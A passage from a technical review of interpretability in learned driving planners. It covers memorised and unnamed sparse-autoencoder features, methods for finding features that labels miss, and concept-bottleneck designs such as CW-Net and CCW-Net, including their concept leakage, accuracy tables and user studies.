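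Bench2Drive routes start from a standstill and continue for much longer, so the planner can't use the car's initial motion as a cue. The memory-based planner still finished 21 of 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five in which another vehicle merges from a slip road, because it had learned to always slow down there. In RealEngine, another simulator, its score fell to 28.1 in tests with artificially inserted road users, compared with 53.8 for the camera version.

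Because Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner, their experiment shows what is enough for a high NAVSIM score, not what DrivoR's features represent when its cameras work. The result makes a high score poor evidence that a planner has features for current traffic or signals. It also suggests a category, "usually crowded here", that a local driver would understand but labels for single frames would miss, because it isn't visible in the picture.

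The researchers also tested whether DrivoR had memorised places during training. When they trained its camera version without any data from Pittsburgh, it scored 42.7 on scenes from that city, compared with 39.0 for the version trained on all cities. Memorised streets therefore don't explain its overall performance, although a few features could still respond to one street without noticeably changing an average over many scenes.

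### Features tied to one recording

Evidence for such features in driving networks is slight. Motzkus and colleagues found a unit in the Wayformer forecaster that seemed specific to one scenario, and several GTRS features may reflect repeated views of the same vehicle. Researchers have studied the question more systematically in robot arms that run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

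Swann, McGranahan and colleagues concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most sparse autoencoder features in vision-language-action (VLA) models correspond to memorised stretches of particular training demonstrations. They classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for the OpenVLA model, according to Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*.

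Ahmed and colleagues think this result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the activation vectors for a camera frame before training the SAE, which can mix information about the scene, the instruction and the coming movement. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on each vector separately. They also fixed a list of possible names in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl". They gave a feature a name only if the name was true almost every time the feature fired, and the feature fired in at least a minimum share of the cases where the name was true. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes, with no single episode supplying too many of the firings.

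For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, raising one named feature made the robot move as the name predicted in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. This is convincing evidence that general features exist. But the procedure drops features that match nothing on the list, so the named ones can't show how common memorised features are. An SAE could contain hundreds of general features and thousands of memorised ones.

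Swann and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets promote general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features by four measures from their work: how many episodes a feature fires in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it fires.

In driving, low episode coverage wouldn't be enough to call a feature memorised, because a good level-crossing feature would also fire in very few drives. Researchers would need to test the feature at a second level crossing, and on another day's drive past the first crossing. A general feature should fire at both crossings on both days. A feature that tracks the place should fire only at the first crossing, on both days, and a feature that tracks the recording should fire only on the original drive. The repeated drives that Löwens and colleagues used for their memories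 would suit this test.

### Unnamed features in image and chess networks

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image network DINOv2, uses the name "Elsewhere" for features that fire across a picture except on the object they concern. A heat map of such a feature for cyclists would highlight the background, so someone might call the feature "road surface", although it fires only when a cyclist is present. Motzkus and Bernhard gave a similar warning about heat maps.

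Driving planners often start from pretrained image networks, so they could inherit features like this. The DINOv2 result makes that worth checking, but it doesn't show that the features remain after a planner is trained or affect the path it plans. Removing the cyclist from the image would be a simple way to tell an "Elsewhere" feature, which should switch off, from a road-surface feature, which should stay active.

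Other patterns may be invisible even to someone who knows where to look. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied "non-robust" features, which predict an image's class well but change under tiny alterations that people don't notice. They made such alterations to photographs so that a trained network assigned them to another class, then labeled the photographs with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this dataset could still classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried useful information about the classes.

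Researchers disagree about how useful non-robust patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that really useful patterns should also help networks that learn in other ways, and that non-robust patterns do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some alterations exploit a blind spot in one particular network rather than any pattern in the data.

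Imitation rewards a camera-based driving policy for using any pattern that predicts what the driver did, just as training rewards an image classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label. Some useful patterns may therefore be invisible to people. The experiments don't show that driving policies rely on such patterns, and they can't apply directly to policies that receive lists of vehicles instead of pixels.

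In a more hopeful example from chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself without human games. The concepts seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four leading grandmasters studied example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions. With so few players, it is hard to separate learning a new concept from ordinary practice, but the result suggests that people can learn some categories before anyone has named them.

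There is less reason to expect new knowledge in a planner that imitates human drivers than in AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. Jeon and colleagues' driving policy is closer to AlphaZero because it was trained by reinforcement learning. Teaching its concepts to people would still be harder than teaching AlphaZero's, because a driving scene, unlike a chess position, doesn't show everything that matters.

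### Why tests with labels miss these features

A feature unrelated to all the labels adds nothing to any probe's score, so it never appears in the results. A feature that overlaps with a label may instead be misnamed. If "night" is the closest label for a feature that responds to wet roads at night, a researcher who names every feature after its closest label will call it a night feature.

Changing the input, as in the vehicle-removal test, can show that a network relies on a cue nobody thought to label, but researchers still have to choose what to remove.

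To start from the features instead, they could predict each feature's activation from all the available labels and measure what is left over. If $z_t$ is the activation in frame $t$, $\bar z$ its average and $\hat z_t$ the prediction, the unexplained share on new drives is

$$U = \frac{\sum_t (z_t - \hat z_t)^2}{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)^2}.$$

If the labels leave much of a feature's variation unexplained, that is only a reason to study the feature more closely, because some of the unexplained variation is noise. A matching feature from an SAE trained with a different random seed would give a rough ceiling on how much the labels could predict. If the matching feature predicts 80% of the variation and the labels predict 30%, about half of the variation reflects something that both SAEs found and the labels don't capture. If adding the car's speed and the direction of the next target point to the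 labels raises their prediction to about 80%, the feature is probably tracking one of those cues. If most of the unexplained variation is between whole drives, the feature may be tied to particular recordings.

Combining labels could reveal that a feature responds to a mixture of concepts. In an invented example, a feature fires on 100 of 1,000 frames. "Wet road" is true in 150 frames and "night" in 300, and each shares 90 frames with the feature. Researchers can measure the match by dividing the number of shared frames by the number in which either the label is true or the feature fires. This gives 0.56 for "wet road" and 0.29 for "night". "Wet road and night" is true in 95 frames and shares 85 with the feature, so it scores 0.77.

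A search over enough combinations of labels can find a good match by chance. With 50 labels, there are 156,800 ways to join three with "and" if each can also appear with "not". Researchers would have to choose the combination on one set of drives and score it on another. Even then, a long formula with many exceptions might just list the situations in which the feature happened to fire.

People might also recognise a category without being able to put it into words. Researchers could show them scenes in which a feature fires and others in which it doesn't, then ask which of two new scenes activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The new scenes should come from other drives, and each pair should match in speed and type of road, or people could succeed by spotting motorways. For comparison, researchers could run the same test on a random direction in activation space, where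 there may be nothing to learn, and on a known red-light feature, where the answer is easy.

Someone who predicts well may be able to explain the rule, and that explanation is the missing description. If they can't explain it, they have learned an unnamed category, as the grandmasters perhaps did. Scores near 50% would leave the question open.

### Unnamed or only undescribed

A sceptic could say that a more patient observer would find words for all of these features. This is hard to refute, because repeated failures to describe a feature don't prove that no good description exists. A successful description can settle the matter for a given feature. Other people should be able to use it to predict the feature's activation on new drives about as well as the feature's twin from another SAE does, and changing only the described property in an image should switch the feature on or off.

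Some features may be hard to describe because a small SAE, like those for SMTS and GTRS, merged unrelated concepts. If a larger SAE splits a puzzling feature into one for wet roads and one for brake lights, the strange category came from the small SAE rather than the planner. A feature that disappears when researchers change the random seed is also a poor candidate for a category that drivers have no word for.

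A more direct test for imperceptible patterns is to apply the same mild filter to every image, for example one that removes the finest detail. This is fairer than crafting changes that people can't see, which might switch off almost any feature, including one that tracks red lights well in ordinary traffic. If people in a blind comparison can't tell the filtered scenes from the originals, but one feature stops firing while most others hardly change, that feature depends on detail that people don't perceive, even if someone later finds a mathematical description of it.

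## Planners given named concepts by design

Engineers can build scene concepts into a planner during training instead of searching for them afterward. They choose a list of concept names, label recorded drives with them, and train particular units to predict the labels. This determines which unit should represent "pedestrian", but it doesn't guarantee that the unit represents only that concept or that the planner uses it.

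### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named units through which the whole decision must pass. One part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input $x$, and another part, $f$, computes the decision from the concepts alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

Training usually rewards both correct concepts and correct decisions. An engineer can then raise the activation of the "red light" unit by hand and check whether the car stops.

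Xiao and colleagues' controller in CARLA was a strict example of a planner given named concepts by design. It received three hazards and the lane angle, and because it was tuned by hand, it couldn't learn to extract anything else from them.

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) is an early and looser example. It compares each video frame with written descriptions of road scenes, using a pretrained network that represents images and text in the same space. The similarity scores form the bottleneck, and another network uses them to predict the steering angle and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The system performed about as well as a network with unnamed visual features.

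This approach doesn't require anyone to label individual frames. However, each similarity score is essentially a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector, so the scores for enough different descriptions will together determine the whole vector. A bottleneck with a long list of descriptions may therefore remove very little of the information in the image vector.

### A concept layer inside an existing planner

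The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a bottleneck to a working planner. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes tests in a Motional robotaxi on a private track. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes the planner as an older experimental one with "notable gaps".

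The original planner uses trajectory scoring:

1. A generator and a scene encoder propose 146 candidate paths.
2. A network combines the scene with each path $\tau_i$ into a vector $z_i$.
3. A reward network gives each $z_i$ a score, and the path with the best score wins.

CW-Net leaves the first two steps frozen and replaces the third. A small classifier $C$ turns $z_i$ into concept values, and a new reward network $R'$ computes the score from them:

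$$r_i = R'\big(C(z_i)\big).$$

Half of the training objective rewards $C$ for matching the concept labels, and the other half rewards $R'$ for choosing the same path as the original planner. The researchers also built a parallel version in which the original planner drives and the classifier only displays concepts. That version is essentially a probe and has a probe's usual limits.

The available annotations largely determined the concepts. In an earlier version of the study, one dataset had 500,000 scenes and eight concepts, and another had 3 million scenes and ten. MIT reports a training set of 130 million labelled examples, but the number of distinct scenes may be much smaller, because the earlier version counted each scene about 140 times, once per candidate path.

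Some of the names don't mean what a driver would expect. "Fast" means anything above 2 metres per second, which is jogging pace. "Traffic light" means the car was close to a traffic light of any colour, so neither list contains a concept for a red light.

### Driving and concept accuracy

The researchers compared CW-Net with the original planner on scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded drives. In each pair of figures, the original planner comes first.

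| Situation | Scenes | Path error at 5 seconds | Progress relative to human | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 0.778 / 0.780 m | 93.9% / 94.0% | 90.9% / 90.9% |
| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 0.930 / 0.930 m | 99.0% / 99.0% | 94.3% / 94.5% |
| Starting from a standstill | 919 | 1.250 / 1.244 m | 73.6% / 74.1% | 80.3% / 80.7% |

Adding the concept layer barely reduced driving ability, and Tomov likewise puts the difference below 1%. This is a practical advantage, although the original planner wasn't especially good at starting from a standstill.

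The concept units themselves were much less accurate. The next table shows results for the ten-concept version on scenes held out from training.

| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (1–2 metres per second) | 73% | 93% | 82 |
| Fast | 49% | 86% | 63 |
| Passenger pick-up or drop-off zone | 30% | 86% | 44 |
| Intersection | 20% | 65% | 31 |
| Stopped | 16% | 81% | 27 |
| Traffic light nearby | 16% | 62% | 25 |
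| Pedestrian nearby | 3% | 84% | 7 |
| Stop sign nearby | 3% | 84% | 5 |
| Following a vehicle | 2% | 84% | 4 |
| Cyclist nearby | 0% | 42% | 0 |

A pedestrian was nearby for only about one in thirty of the pedestrian unit's firings. The researchers reported an average accuracy of 54%, but their accuracy figures for individual concepts equal the mean of precision and recall, so these figures aren't accuracies in the usual sense.

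These scores come from the earlier version, and MIT now describes the concept predictions as accurate. But *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (The Rundown) notes that the published paper's supplementary results also contain classification errors.

Kenny and colleagues argue that poor concept scores can be useful. If the planner hasn't learned to distinguish two things, its concept layer will confuse them, and that confusion may explain the car's mistakes. This is reasonable, but the classifier has to serve two objectives and may lose information that $z_i$ contains. A separate probe on $z_i$ would show whether the confusion comes from the planner or from CW-Net.

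### A traffic cone and a cyclist

During the tests, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but CW-Net showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" although no such vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. This was a good test of the driver's explanation, but it doesn't confirm that the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stops. To confirm that, the researchers could have held the concept's unit at a low value and checked whether the planner still stopped the car.

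In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist while the cyclist unit's activation stayed low. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but engineers hadn't configured the experimental planner to use cyclist data. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system stopped the car. The display made the driver more cautious, which turned out to be justified.

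This is the best case for CW-Net because the problem could not be seen from the car's movement alone. But the low value was weak evidence, because in the earlier results the cyclist unit missed more than half of the scenes with cyclists, and nearly all its firings were false alarms. Only the later investigation established why the car had stopped.

In another event, the car braked for no visible reason while the stopped-vehicle concept was active. The researchers later traced the braking to a failure in the path generator, which runs before the concept layer. CW-Net can therefore explain how the planner ranked the candidate paths, but not why a better one was missing.

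### What the displays did for people

The published study included two online experiments, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts and one with 99 participants. The larger experiment compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The researchers reported that explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including in surprising events. The Rundown adds that a person was driving when the researchers recorded the larger experiment's public-road scenes, and that nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

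In an earlier experiment, 120 recruits watched videos of three events from the track. One group saw the concept explanations, while the control group read only that the car had learned from human experts. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken explanation. The average was 3.37 with concept explanations and 5.46 without, a large effect of about 1.6 standard deviations.

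The result shows that the explanations persuaded people, but not that people can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. The researchers originally included the braking event caused by the path generator, and its explanation also changed people's views significantly. They left it out of the reported results after discovering that the active concept hadn't caused the braking. The 99-person experiment is more informative because it tested predictions and gave its control group useful information too.

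Drivers would also have to read such a display in time. According to The Rundown, the researchers cautioned that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them.

### Concept leakage

CW-Net's planner acts only on the concept values, so Tomov calls its explanations "causally faithful". But a unit trained to carry one concept may also carry other information that the decision uses, a problem called concept leakage.

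For example, a "red light" unit might output 0.95 when the lane beyond the light is clear and 0.90 when it is blocked. A person reading the display would take both values to mean "red light", but a trained scorer can learn to use the difference as information about whether the lane is blocked.

CW-Net probably depends on leakage, meaning that its concept values carry information beyond their labels. As plain labels, its eight concepts would allow only $3 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 48$ combinations (three steering directions, two speed classes and three yes-or-no concepts), too few to distinguish 146 candidate paths. Many labels, such as "intersection", may also be the same for most paths in a scene. Yet the new scorer drove almost identically to the original and matched its choices with a reported accuracy of 94%. If it received only the concept values, small differences between those values must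 have determined which path it chose.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested CW-Net more directly on two simpler tasks. Julie Shah, a senior author of CW-Net, also worked on this study. In one task, a policy controls an aircraft that follows another. It has two pairs of mutually exclusive concepts: "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit", and "climb" or "dive".

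The test compares two similar moments that differ in one pair of concepts, such as climbing in one and diving in the other, both during lead pursuit. "Lag pursuit" is absent from both. The researchers replace the "lag pursuit" unit's value from one moment with its value from the other and measure how much the pitch and roll commands change. If the unit carried only its own concept, the commands should hardly change.

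They repeat this for every concept, then calculate the share of the total effect that comes from concepts that are present. They also apply the test to CarRacing, a simple driving game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight". The table includes their own design, CCW-Net, explained below.

| Network | Effect from present concepts, aircraft | Effect from present concepts, CarRacing | Control error, aircraft | Control error, CarRacing |
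|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% | 0.122 | 0.0015 |
| CCW-Net without causal training | 88.1% | 87.5% | 0.124 | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% | 0.125 | 0.0419 |

Two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present at a time, so CW-Net's shares are what one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the units. Yet CW-Net predicted the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time. Concept units can therefore be accurate even when the decision uses them in ways their names don't suggest.

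The shares don't measure the size of the total effect. If all the units with unchanged labels moved the aircraft's commands only slightly, an even split among them would matter little. Rountree and colleagues also didn't test the Motional planner, so the aircraft result supports the argument about that planner's 146 paths but doesn't prove it.

An ordinary concept bottleneck had a similar problem in a test on photographs of birds. Rountree and colleagues set 112 attributes, such as "has yellow belly", to absent one at a time. Attributes already labelled absent accounted for 58% of the total change in the output. A few of these changes may come from attributes the network had wrongly predicted as present, since its concept accuracy was 97.7%.

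### Attempts to stop leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1, which removes the small differences. For CW-Net, this would give many candidate paths the same score, so the planner would need more concepts or another way to choose among them.

CCW-Net instead gives each concept a vector. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction describes how, for example whether a left turn is tight or wide. The final part of the network is built so that a vector of length zero contributes nothing to the output. Extra training terms reward the network when absent concepts have no effect, when present ones are enough to produce the right action, and when their effects simply add up.

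Most of the improvement came from the architecture, but in CarRacing the control error was about 28 times CW-Net's. Rountree and colleagues watched both policies complete the task, so the difference may not matter much there. Still, the difference suggests that CW-Net's close imitation relied partly on information in units for absent concepts.

Vectors also make leakage harder to define. In the aircraft task, each vector has 16 numbers, and nobody labels its direction. A "lead pursuit" vector could carry the distance to the other aircraft, and in the test the effect would count as coming from a concept that was present. The method is more reliable at keeping absent concepts from influencing the output than at limiting present concepts to the meaning of their names.

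One of the training terms may also be unsuitable for road scenes. It penalises any change in the output when the researchers swap a concept's "absent" vector for a "present" one. In the aircraft task, this produces impossible combinations, such as climbing and diving at once, which the policy can safely ignore. But a road scene with an added pedestrian is possible, and the planner should respond to it. A driving version would need to apply this term only to concepts that exclude each other.

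### Concepts missing from the list

If a bottleneck has no unit for something the planner needs, either the car drives worse or the information passes through units with other names. CW-Net drove no worse without a unit for red lights. The original planner may not have used the light's colour, or the colour may have influenced the values of the "traffic light" or "stopped" units.

Rountree and colleagues removed one aircraft concept at a time and retrained the network. The remaining concepts' share of the effect fell from 97.3% to between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept removed. In CarRacing, the share ranged from 65.8% to 82.1%, compared with 75.3% for the full list. They describe this as graceful degradation, but a high share may only mean that a remaining concept has taken over the missing concept's role under the wrong name.

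A longer list reduces the problem but requires more labels. Labeling only 10% of the data did little harm. The share fell by 4.0 points in the aircraft task and rose by 2.6 in CarRacing, both within the variation between training runs. Errors in 10% of the labels did much more harm, lowering the share from 97.3% to 71.6% in the aircraft task and from 75.3% to 61.8% in CarRacing, while concept accuracy hardly changed. For driving, labeling fewer scenes carefully may therefore be better than labeling millions automatically.

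A list of named concepts can't include categories that nobody has thought to name. An engineer can test for such gaps by adding a few unlabelled units beside the named ones and measuring how much driving improves. If it improves a lot, the list is missing something important. If it doesn't, the list may be complete, or the named units may already be carrying the missing information along with their own concepts.

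### Maps and forecasts beside the plan

Many driving networks have auxiliary heads, which are extra outputs that predict a road map, nearby objects or their movements. Engineers train these heads together with the planner on shared activations $h$:

$$\text{plan} = P(h), \qquad \text{map} = M(h).$$

Training the map head changes $h$, which may help the planner. But after training, the plan in this formula doesn't depend on the map. The two can disagree, and the map is then an unreliable explanation of the plan.

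PARA-Drive, a 2024 network from NVIDIA, has heads for maps, forecasts and occupied space that run in parallel with the planner. The plan depends on the activations they share, not on the named outputs, so engineers can switch the heads off after training without changing the planned path. Doing so makes the network nearly three times as fast.

UniAD (2023) plans only partly with named concepts. Its tracking, mapping and forecasting parts pass each other unlabelled vectors instead of finished boxes or lane lines. The planner combines the forecasting part's vector for the ego vehicle with a shared overhead representation of the scene. A final step then moves the path away from areas predicted to be occupied, and this prediction is the only named output that affects the path.

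GTRS, by contrast, chooses a path by combining the predictions of its heads, so its decision depends on named outputs. However, the names describe the quality of a path rather than objects in the scene.

The plan and the auxiliary outputs can diverge in practice too. In one case, TransFuser mapped a bend fairly accurately but planned a path into the oncoming lane. When VAD was given blank images, its object detection failed but its path error hardly changed.

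Auxiliary training can still improve driving. Zhang and colleagues' planners drove better when they were also trained to locate traffic lights and signs, presumably because the shared activations then contained more information about those objects. To check whether a planner relies on that information, researchers could alter the shared activations until the auxiliary head's output changes from a green light to a red one, then see whether the car stops more often than after random changes of the same size.
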